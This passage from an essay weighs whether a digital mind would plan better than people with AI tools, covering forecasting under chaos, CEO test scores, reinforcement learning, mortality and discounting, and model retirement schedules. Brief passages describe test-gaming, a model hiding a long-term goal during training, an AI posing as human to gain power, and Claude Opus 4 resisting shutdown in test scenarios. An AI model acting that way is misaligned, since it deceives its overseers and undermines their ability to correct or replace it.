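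Growth can reverse the pattern in the table. Suppose traffic grows at a steady underlying rate, with random swings of about 10% a year around it, and a planner misjudges the underlying rate by one percentage point. On a logarithmic scale, the expected squared error after *n* years is 0.01*n* from the random swings plus 0.0001*n*² from the misjudged rate.

| Years ahead | Error from random swings | Error from the misjudged rate | Share from the misjudged rate |
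|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Nobody can predict the random swings. But a planner who knew the true growth rate would remove 1% of the error in a one-year forecast and half of the error in a hundred-year forecast, so this planner's advantage increases with distance. A port's traffic, for example, would grow to 2.7 times its current level in fifty years at 2% a year, and to 4.4 times at 3%.

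Barak replied by separating the future into a predictable part and a chaotic part. The predictable part may well keep growing, but a fairly simple baseline approximates it best. The chaotic part is noise in the long run. Barak added that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so over long periods the simple part will account for most of the accuracy. In the port example, this would mean anyone with a few decades of traffic figures can estimate the growth rate about as well as a digital mind could.

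Kosoy found the argument about noise suspect unless Barak could make it more rigorous. Kosoy proposed instead that processes run at many speeds at once. A fast process settles into an equilibrium, and slower processes gradually shift that equilibrium. Planners can therefore start with the slow processes and work back to what they should do now. A port planner might start with sea level and the growth of trade, and leave the queue of trucks at the gate for later.

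Kosoy is right that chaos in a bounded system can't show that foresight stops being useful in a growing one. But this doesn't show that a digital mind would judge growth any better than simple extrapolation, which works well when growth is steady. The harder problem may be predicting where the growth will happen. A New York planner in 1955 could have forecast the growth of trade perfectly and still been wrong about which side of the Hudson would get it.

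### Being one step ahead

Another commenter on the essay argued that even a small gain in foresight could be very valuable. An army may win because it can predict the weather one day further ahead than its enemy, and an investor who predicts prices slightly better than others can make a fortune. In a winner-take-all market, a planner only needs to be slightly ahead of its rival.

The value of one step depends on how much luck is involved. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $1 billion. Each firm's result is its skill plus luck, and one firm's edge in skill is a tenth of the typical spread of luck. The more skilled firm wins about 53% of the time, so its edge is worth about $28 million. Over a hundred independent contests, it would have about a two in three chance of winning more than it lost. An investor may get a hundred contests in a month, while a port authority might choose a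 new site once in fifty years. So the commenter's point is strongest for frequent decisions, or for a contest whose winner gains a lasting edge in the next one.

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger accepts part of the argument, agreeing that some skills have a low ceiling, such as planning a pinball's path beyond a few bounces. But Heninger argues that in a chaotic system, the skill needed to do as well as possible doesn't have to fall with distance, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them is itself difficult. Instead, the benefit of each further increase in intelligence falls. Distance in years is also too crude a measure, because it ignores how chaotic or complex the system is.

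On this view, extra intelligence should help most at intermediate distances, where good predictions are possible but hard to make. Both rivals predict well close up, and neither can do much better than a simple rule very far out. Barak and Edelman believe something close to this, but Heninger draws a different conclusion from it. An argument that the difference in skill is smaller than one might expect doesn't show that the difference is close to zero. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and Heninger thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligent AI system.

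The first table supports Heninger on the mathematics. The best forecaster's error is always lower than the weaker one's, although by year ten the difference rounds to zero at two decimal places. Whether such a difference matters depends on how much is at stake and how much extra thinking it takes.

### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman looked for evidence in the kinds of people who do long-term jobs. They reasoned that if the ability to process information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders should come from about the top 0.1% of people on tests of that ability, three standard deviations above the average. They used figures from research by Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests.

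| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
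| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The leaders scored lower than the professionals and earned more. Barak and Edelman concluded that this kind of ability matters less for long-term decisions than for engineering, law or medicine. Companies might in principle do better with cleverer chief executives, but Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies already paying so much for them are all making the same mistake.

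The inference is weak, because an average score can't show whether the returns to ability diminish. Suppose that suitability for running a large firm depends on test ability and on unrelated traits such as charisma, stamina and luck. Suppose also that the correlation between ability and suitability is 0.25, that every extra unit of ability adds the same amount to suitability, and that firms pick from the most suitable thousandth of people. Those people average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean for suitability, so their average ability is 0.25 × 3.37, or about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large firms, even though the model assumes no diminishing returns.

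The same model gives little reason to expect an AI chief executive to dominate. With a correlation of 0.25, a candidate who was average in every other respect would need to be more than 13 standard deviations above the mean in ability to be as suitable as the typical person chosen. No human has ever come close to that level. A digital mind might reach it, but nobody knows whether the relationship would hold so far outside the human range.

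The comparison itself also has problems. Large-firm chief executives scored only a tenth of a point below lawyers and judges, so the contrast depends heavily on doctors, economists and the heads of small firms. Medical schools select for academic ability, which is close to what the army tested, while mayors don't have to pass an exam to take office. Among chief executives, scores rise with firm size, and bigger firms presumably involve more people and longer plans. Heninger adds that any trade-off between intelligence and something else a chief executive needs, such as charisma, could produce the same data.

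When a critic called this the weakest point in the essay, Edelman, who comments as benedelman, agreed that it might be. He wrote that good evidence about how intelligence affects long-term planning in complex systems is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about the thesis. Barak and Edelman had told readers that the essay was closer to Barak's views. Edelman still thought that even if firms would gain from cleverer chief executives, they might get all of that gain by giving their current ones better AI tools.

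### Learning from distant rewards

A digital mind also has to learn long-term planning somehow. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens those that led to a reward. Barak and Edelman argue that the useful signal may shrink exponentially when the reward comes only at the end of a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system finishes a task of 100 steps about 37% of the time. It finishes a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could get around this because a game allows few moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. Planners in the real world can't go back this way, for example to 1969 to try building the Singapore terminal somewhere else.

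The 2022 claim that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is now out of date. Developers use it to train language models on mathematics and programming, and the leading systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The exponential formula still holds, but it assumes a fixed chance of failure at each step, and that chance can be reduced. If it drops from 1% to 0.1%, the system finishes the 1,000-step task 37% of the time. A model that has learned from a vast amount of text starts with a much lower chance of failure than one that begins by acting at random. In programming, a system can also test its work often and restart from a saved copy.

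These successes count against the general claim that reinforcement learning can't handle long tasks. They are weaker evidence about strategy, because a person can check a day's programming as soon as it is finished, which makes it short-term work by Barak and Edelman's definition. A developer who wanted to reward a system for good fifty-year plans would have to wait fifty years to see how each plan turned out. The system would instead have to learn from simulations or shorter tasks and apply the skill to long-term plans.

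One critic of Barak and Edelman's essay thought that training on short tasks limits long-term planning much less than they suppose. On this view, nearly all long tasks provide plenty of feedback along the way to someone who knows what to look for, and most of what people call long-term planning is ordinary short-term thinking about a distant subject. Reasoning through a fifty-year plan, for example, may take an afternoon. Language models learn by predicting the next word, yet they pick up a good deal about how events unfold over years because people have written about it. Barak expected that AI systems able to work alone for long periods would do so through a series of small advances that people can understand, as a self-driving car would cross the United States by driving from one place to the next.

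Learning on the job is slow for a single system. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while developers would train future AI systems on about a trillion. That is half a million years of a worker's experience (they wrote five million, an arithmetic error). They infer that training will determine many of a system's basic abilities before it starts work. But a million copies that pooled their experience, each learning at a worker's pace, would take in two trillion tokens a year. Pooling would help only with what the copies could observe within that year.

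Training may also affect patience. Barak and Edelman expect a system trained on short tasks to care about each task separately. For example, an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could write a faulty test now, accept a low reward, and pass easily from then on. If training rewarded each task by itself, the system would have no reason to do this. Critics replied that training might produce long-term goals by accident. If developers discover some cheating only months later and train the system not to repeat it, the system may learn to avoid anything that could look bad, even much later. Edelman called it speculative but plausible that a system with a hidden long-term goal would behave well in training to protect that goal. Either way, a digital mind's patience would come from how people trained it, not from its inability to die.

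### People with AI tools

The essay's whole argument depends on comparing the digital mind with people who have AI tools. Barak and Edelman defend this comparison by arguing that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck for human achievement since the development of language. Newton was not obviously cleverer than Archimedes, but he had far more of other people's work to build on. Kosoy answered that one computer can be vastly more efficient than another even when both can do the same calculations. Barak replied that the fair comparison is between whole systems, and that people would have AI tools for all the work that requires speed and memory.

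In the 1990s and 2000s, chess teams of a human and a program could consistently beat programs playing alone. As Barak and Edelman note, there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human had become unnecessary. Their case depends on strategy in business and politics being different from chess in this respect, which the argument about unpredictability is meant to show.

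The head of a company like Amazon, one commenter argued, can read perhaps a thousand pages a day, most of them summaries of summaries. An AI chief executive could read the company's raw records, which the commenter guessed would be tens of millions of times as much information, and might notice that two distant departments were solving the same problem. The commenter saw a dilemma here for a firm with a human at the top. If one mind gains by seeing all of this together, the firm lacks that advantage. If short-horizon AI can find all the patterns and work out what to do about them, the human is only approving decisions, and the firm has in effect built a long-horizon AI out of short-horizon parts.

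The dilemma is a good one, but a person who approves decisions still has some control. Someone who chooses whether a port should aim for profit, jobs or military use is setting its goals, even if AI systems do all the analysis. In that case the firm could plan as well as its rival without handing over control, and the digital mind would have no decision-making advantage. This stops working if the person can no longer tell whether the recommendations serve the chosen goal. In Kosoy's version of this problem, even short-term goals can be hard to specify, so people may not be able to get their AI tools to pursue exactly what they want. An AI system with the tools' abilities built in might not have the same trouble.

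The essay also supposed that people might extract useful short-term parts from a long-term AI system and get most of the benefit with less of the risk. Edelman later accepted that this would probably be extremely hard. The comparison can still hold without this assumption, provided developers build good short-horizon AI directly, as they have been doing.

Barak thought human-led organisations would also have an advantage because other people trust them. Voters choose leaders largely by whose side they seem to be on, and an AI candidate would have to be much better than a human one to overcome suspicion. Kosoy replied that an AI system could pose as a human or work through a willing front man. That might get it into power, but it would not improve its fifty-year plans.

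### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts that people could measure. One is how quickly the best forecasters lose their lead over a simple rule as the horizon lengthens. The two sides assume different rates without data. Another is whether better forecasters are also better at judging long-run trends, as Kosoy's argument assumes.

Barak and Edelman asked for experiments on how noise affects reinforcement learning, and in particular on whether larger models lose their lead over smaller ones as the environment becomes less predictable. Researchers could run these in simulated companies, where they control the length of the game and the amount of randomness. If large models kept their lead in long, noisy games, that would count against the essay's main claim. If the lead disappeared, the claim's defenders would still have to show that the simulation was unpredictable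 in the same way as the real world.

Evidence could also settle the contest between the two firms, but only slowly. The most striking progress in AI since 2022 has been in fields such as programming and mathematics, where others can check the work soon after it is done. This fits the prediction that AI engineers would prove more useful than AI chief executives. But the same pattern would also have appeared if AI systems were going to excel at long-term strategy, because four years is too short for a ten-year strategy to succeed or fail.

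Part of the dispute is about what counts as long-term planning. In the discussion of the essay, Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term only if progress on some combination of short-term measures can't explain it. By that standard, Singapore's 1969 decision wasn't purely long-term once the terminal had opened, since officials could count the containers every year. Someone who defines long-term planning this narrowly may well find that it seldom helps, even if a digital mind makes better fifty-year decisions of the ordinary kind, where progress can be measured along the way.

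## Whether mortality is what makes people short-sighted

A forecast for year fifty is useful only to a planner who gives that year some weight. Removing death would leave most of people's discounting of the future in place, according to the standard method economists use to calculate how much of it comes from mortality. This weakens the common argument that a digital mind would be patient because it would not expect to die, which assumes that people are short-sighted because their lives are short.

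### How death enters the discount rate

The method comes from Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). A person who cares only about what they live to enjoy values a future benefit less because they may be dead when it arrives. They may also value it less out of pure time preference, meaning they would care less about a later benefit even if they were sure to be alive.

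If a person's annual risk of death is *h* and their rate of pure time preference is *ρ*, they give a benefit *n* years away a weight of (1 − *h*)ⁿ/(1 + *ρ*)ⁿ. When both rates are small, this is nearly the same as discounting at *ρ* + *h*. With a 1% risk of death and a 3% time preference, an outcome fifty years away gets a weight of about 0.14. Removing the risk of death would raise the weight only to 0.23, whereas removing the time preference would raise it to 0.61.

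The chance of dying is not the same every year, of course. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, uses a common model in which the hazard grows exponentially with age. It is about 0.8% a year at 65 and doubles every six or seven years. Extending the same curve back to age 40 gives these weights for a person with a 3% time preference:

| Years ahead | Chance of being alive | Weight from time preference alone | Weight with mortality |
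|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 88% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Mortality hardly affects a 40-year-old's plans for the next ten years, but it cuts the weight of outcomes fifty years away by about two-thirds. A port planner of that age who cared only about their own lifetime would have a reason to neglect the 2060s, though time preference would still account for more of the neglect than mortality would.

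Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, doubts that pure time preference needs to exist. In Bommier's alternative, people have none, but they dislike risk in how well their life as a whole goes. Someone who might die young therefore prefers to enjoy things early, to avoid a life that is both short and joyless.

Suppose a person gets one unit of enjoyment in each of two periods and has a 90% chance of surviving to the second. They can have one extra unit now or a larger extra later. By Yaari's method, with no time preference, the later extra has to be 11% larger to make up for the risk of dying. If the person instead judges a life by the square root of its total enjoyment, one way to express dislike of risk, the later extra has to be 16% larger, even though this person would not be impatient at all without the risk of death.

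If Bommier is right, a human who could not die would be perfectly patient. We can't test this by watching how people save as long as they all face the same mortality, because Bommier proves that the two theories can then fit the same behaviour almost exactly. Their predictions differ only when mortality changes. But the discount rate in Bommier's model is proportional to the current hazard of death, which at age 40 is only about 0.06% a year on the curve above. Dislike of risk would have to multiply it by about fifty to produce a discount rate of 3%.

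### How impatient people are

Discount rates in experiments are usually far above 3%. Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, offered people $50 immediately or a larger sum in three months. The control group wanted $72.84 to wait, which compounds to about 350% a year. *Patience could increase longevity* (Medical Xpress, 2022) describes a 1966 Swedish survey that asked 13,000 children aged 12 and 13 whether they would prefer 100 kronor now or 1,000 in five years. A child who chose the 100 was discounting at more than 58% a year, far above any healthy 13-year-old's annual risk of death.

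Mortality also fails to explain how human discounting changes with delay. Psychologists usually describe it with a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum *x* that arrives after *d* days is worth *x*/(1 + *kd*) now. A larger *k* means more impatience. With *k* = 0.013, a typical figure for human subjects, $100 is worth about $72 if it comes in a month and $17 if it comes in a year. If its value instead fell by 28% every month, $100 in a year would be worth only $2 now. People therefore discount the first month of a delay much more steeply than later months. The risk of dying follows the opposite pattern, because it is tiny now and grows with age.

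Choices about money reflect more than how much people care about their future selves. Someone may need cash this week or doubt that the experimenter will pay in three months, and neither motive comes from having a short life. The same people may have pensions and mortgages at a few percent a year, so a rate of 350% probably exaggerates how little they value the future.

### Longer lives and thoughts of death

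Yaari's and Bommier's theories differ on what happens when mortality changes, so the most useful evidence compares people with different life expectancies. In *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026) used a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. For each person, they looked up the remaining life expectancy for someone of that age and sex in that country. Remaining life expectancy falls faster with age in some countries than in others, and they checked whether patience also falls faster with age in those countries.

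Ten more years of life expectancy was associated with patience that was 0.16 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.09 to 0.23). Accounting for education, income, religion and language barely changed the result. Life expectancy had no clear relation to trust, altruism or willingness to take risks, so people in healthier places were not simply answering every question differently.

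The effect is modest. If the trend stayed linear, fifty extra years of life would add 0.8 standard deviations in patience, making an average person more patient than about four in five people are now. An unlimited lifespan is far outside the data, so we don't know whether the trend would hold. People with similar lifespans already differ greatly in patience. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker et al., 2018) found more variation in preferences within countries than between them.

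The effect is modest, but it is larger than Yaari's method predicts. *Longevity and Patience*, an earlier version of the study by Falk, Hermle and Sunde, estimated that ten more years of life expectancy raise the discount factor by five percentage points. The discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed by a year. If the risk of death were constant, a person with 40 years left would have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and a person with 50 years left would have a 2% chance. Yaari's method would then predict a rise of only about half a point. Bommier's theory allows for a bigger effect, so the estimate is some evidence in its favour.

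The link between life expectancy and patience is weak evidence that mortality makes people short-sighted, because something else that accompanies long life could be making people patient. For example, respondents who thought well of their country's institutions were also more patient, although controlling for this did not weaken the link. Patience may also lengthen life, since the Swedish children who preferred to wait were less likely to die before 65. Sunde and colleagues reduce this problem by using death rates from older generations, which a respondent's own habits can't affect, but they still describe their finding as a correlation.

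They also separated the effect of age from that of having fewer years left. Older people are less patient on average, but among people with the same life expectancy, patience rises until about age 60 and then levels off. The overall decline may therefore come from having fewer years left, while experience or something else about growing older raises patience.

Experiments have tried to change how people think about death. Kelley and Schmeichel asked some of their 118 participants to write about their own death and the others to write about dental pain. Those who wrote about death wanted $66.67 to wait three months, while the others wanted $72.84, so thinking about mortality had apparently made people more patient.

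Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, repeated the experiment with 189 people, following a plan they had registered beforehand. They found an error in the original discount rates and recalculated the effect as 0.58 standard deviations, which their sample was large enough to detect. They found no significant difference between the groups, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In another of their experiments, imagining future events did change discount rates, in line with earlier work. So people's patience depends partly on how they picture the future, but thinking about death for a few minutes probably has little effect on it. This is weak evidence about how patient a mind with no reason to expect death would be, because all the participants were mortal.

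### Caring about what comes after

Yaari's person cares about nothing that happens after they die, but most parents do. Suppose a benefit that arrives after a person's death matters to them a fraction *b* as much as it would if they were alive to see it. If *s* is the chance that they are alive when it arrives, the factor for mortality changes from *s* to *s* + *b*(1 − *s*). With the 3% time preference and 1% hazard used above, a parent who cares half as much about their heirs as about themselves gives a benefit in year fifty a weight of 0.18 instead of 0.14. A parent who cares equally gives it 0.23, the same weight as someone who can't die.

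So the more a planner cares about its successors, the less patience it would gain from living forever. The Swedish officials who planted oaks for warships they would never see acted as though *b* were close to one.

The same reasoning applies to a digital mind. If it wants a port to run well in 2062, it needs only a successor that will finish the job, but if it values only what happens while it is running, it should discount the future by its hazard rate, as Yaari's person does.

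### Institutions that outlive their members

Universities and charities try to build in this concern for successors. The economist James Tobin wrote in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974) that an endowment's trustees are "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He thought they should have no time preference and spend only what the endowment can sustain forever. Their institutions can last long enough to make this sensible. Trammell roughly estimates that half a percent of such institutions fail or drift from their purposes each year, which is lower than a 65-year-old's annual chance of dying.

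Companies disappear much faster. *The mortality of companies* (Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within roughly ten and a half years, whatever their line of business. That implies about a 6.4% chance of disappearing each year, eight times the 65-year-old's chance of dying, and a 4% chance of lasting fifty years. Unlike people, companies did not become more likely to die as they aged. Many merged with other companies or were bought by them, so a terminal or a factory could keep operating under a new owner, but a plan that depended on the old company's management might not continue.

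The people who run an institution may also look less far ahead than the institution could. If a port's chief executive has a 20% chance of leaving each year and cares only about results while in the job, they will give a benefit ten years away about 11% of its full weight, even if they have no time preference and the port is certain to exist then.

Pressure from investors can shorten the horizon further. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Most said they would avoid starting a project that was worth more than it cost if it meant missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. Their reason was that they expected investors to punish the company for a bad quarter, not that they expected to die before the project paid off. A digital chief executive with the same targets would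 have the same reason to reject the project, even if it could run indefinitely. A board that wanted its digital executive to plan for fifty years would have to judge its performance differently, and could already do the same for a human executive.

### Whether language models are patient

Since 2023, researchers have given language models the same choices between sooner and later money that psychologists give people. The early models were less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found this in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that GPT-3.5 prioritized getting a reward sooner over getting a larger one. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested delays from one month to fifty years and sums up to $1,000, and every model discounted later rewards more steeply than people do.

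Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured whole discount curves in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum of $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. They used the choices to estimate, for each delay, the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A model that treats $2,000 in three years as equal to $1,000 now, for example, values money three years away at half its present worth. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger.

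Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models give considerable weight to the future, because a hyperbolic curve falls more slowly at long delays. But a model's patience depends on its discount rate as well as the shape of its curve. A hyperbolic discounter with the typical human *k* of 0.013 per day gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.04, while an exponential discounter at 3% a year gives it 0.86. Their main analysis also left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

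More recent results suggest that models are more patient than people, at least on average. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found values of *k* below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the 0.013 for people. At 0.005, $100 in a year is worth about $35 now, twice what it is worth to the typical person. But the preference changed with the context. Reasoning step by step before answering made a small model more biased towards the present and a somewhat larger one more patient.

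The same researchers tested whether models could apply a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and said the money had to be useful by a date one to five years away. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small open model Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answer depended on the order of the options. Of the 30 models, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, got 95% or more right. Some smaller Claude models reached that level with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

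A model that often picks money it can't receive in time is not patient in any useful sense. Its average discount rate may come from answers that have little to do with time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a similar problem with sums under about $100. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows, and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models tested, including several built for reasoning, did not show this pattern.

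Models also change their choices when someone asks them to. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B toward long-term answers without changing the prompt. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that separates long-term answers from short-term ones, and strengthened it while the model ran. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, although strengthening the pattern too much degraded the writing. Developers may therefore be able to adjust a model's patience after training as well as during it.

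None of these experiments shows how a model would trade off outcomes it had been told to bring about. A language model has no use for $1,000, and may answer as a financial adviser would. An adviser whose client can borrow at 6% should recommend waiting for any safe return above 6%, however impatient the client is. A low discount rate in these tests may only mean that the model has learned this rule. A better test of a long-term planner would give it a budget and a task in which early spending reduces later success, and measure how much it saves for later.

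### Models that last about a year

If today's AI systems discounted the future by their own chance of surviving, they would be extremely impatient, because developers replace them quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's developer site give the schedules. The dates below are for developers' access, and lifetimes are counted from each version's date.

| Model | Version date | Retirement | Months in service |
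|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |

A system with an even chance of retirement each year has about a 3% chance of lasting five years and a one in a thousand chance of lasting ten. In practice, retirement is more like a deadline than a constant yearly risk. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and plans to keep it in service until at least November 2027. It promises 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and OpenAI promises six months for its generally available models unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. A model that valued only what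 happened during its own service would place no value on a port that opened in the 2040s.

A retired model can be preserved. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep every publicly released model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

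OpenAI's schedule includes no similar promise. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a campaign by users to save the model. In October, one of these users proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights, but not its training data or methods.

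If a model's weights are kept, its end is more like an indefinite sleep than a death. A stored model can't revise a plan or notice that ships have changed, but somebody could restart it. How much this helps depends on how long the company lasts. If Anthropic disappeared at the same rate as the listed companies that Daepp and colleagues studied, it would have about a 4% chance of still existing in fifty years. Another organisation might keep the files after that, but the promise doesn't cover that period.

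Keeping a model running costs more than storing it, and Anthropic says the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception. The company formally retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It has not committed to doing the same for every model.

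Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values. It sometimes took harmful actions to avoid shutdown when it had no other option. Fiora Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that older Claude models strongly disliked the prospect of their own retirement and that newer ones mind it much less. If a model objects more to a successor with different values, it may care about what happens after it stops running, much as a parent cares about heirs. But a model's behaviour in an invented scenario is uncertain evidence of a lasting goal.

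An owner that wanted a fifty-year planner could avoid the developers' schedules by downloading a model with public weights and running it on its own computers. If a port authority did this, the hazard rate would depend mainly on its own decisions. But the authority would have to keep preferring its old model while better ones came out every few months. It could instead give each new model the old one's records and instructions, much as Singapore's transport ministers hand over the plan for Tuas. The plan could then last for fifty years even though no single model did, with the port authority supplying the patience.

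## Fatigue, thinking time and reliability over long tasks

Bostrom counts fatigue as a disadvantage for human planners. Even a port authority that follows a plan for fifty years relies on people who get tired. Fatigue certainly limits how long people can work, but it is much less clear whether it worsens their decisions during a normal working day. AI systems also fail on long tasks, in different ways.

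### The parole judges

The best-known evidence that tired people decide differently comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges stopped twice a day to eat. They granted about 65% of requests just after each break, but the share fell to almost zero by the end of the session. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they take the easy option of leaving things as they are.

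Critics doubted that the order of cases was random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found a subtler problem, which is that approvals could fall before a break because judges avoid starting long cases then. Approvals took 7.4 minutes on average and refusals 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires but won't start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, this judge still takes 46% of the cases that will end in refusal but only 12% of those that will end in approval. Since approvals make up 36% of all cases,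 only about 13% of the cases heard at that point end in approval. The judge is no harsher and has only moved the long cases to the next session. The simulation produced a decline much like the real one, although it assumed that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take.

Newer data suggest that part of the effect is real. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 more rulings from the same setting, and approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. The presence of a lawyer didn't explain the decline, and they found little sign that judges were timing their sessions as Glöckner had proposed. (Two of the four researchers had also worked on the original study.)

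Most research on tired decision-makers shows only that their choices change. Meier and colleagues could also test whether parole judges' choices got worse, because they knew which prisoners later returned to prison. For each percentage point that an early slot added to a prisoner's chance of parole, the chance of returning to prison fell by 0.6 points. If the order of cases was as arbitrary as they argue, judges late in a session were refusing parole to people it would have been better to release. The judges recovered after a food break, but hunger or a bad mood could have caused the worse decisions as easily as fatigue.

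### Laboratories, nurses and doctors

The parole study drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. Large replications have found very little depletion. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. A demanding first task worsened performance on the next one by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The effect rose to 0.08 and became significant when the analysis included participants whom the original plan had excluded. An effect of 0.06 would put the average depleted person at the 48th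 percentile of people who were not depleted. But short laboratory tasks may not tire people the way a long shift does.

Nurses on a Swedish medical advice line provide a better test of how a working day affects decisions. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. In the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived, and callers reached them in effectively random order. The first group had been at work for 6.5 hours on average, the second for just over half an hour. If fatigue makes people take short cuts, the first group should have rated more cases as urgent, to be safe, and relied more on their usual rating for each type of complaint.

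Tiredness made little difference to the nurses' urgency ratings or their use of usual ratings. Across 9,648 calls, tired nurses' urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.10. When Andersson and colleagues compared calls just before and just after a break, the small differences were in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction.

In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. People who ring at midnight probably have different complaints, so this difference is weak evidence of fatigue, although many earlier studies would have counted it. The afternoon comparison avoids this problem but is still limited, because nobody measured how tired the nurses felt, and software guided them through each caller's symptoms.

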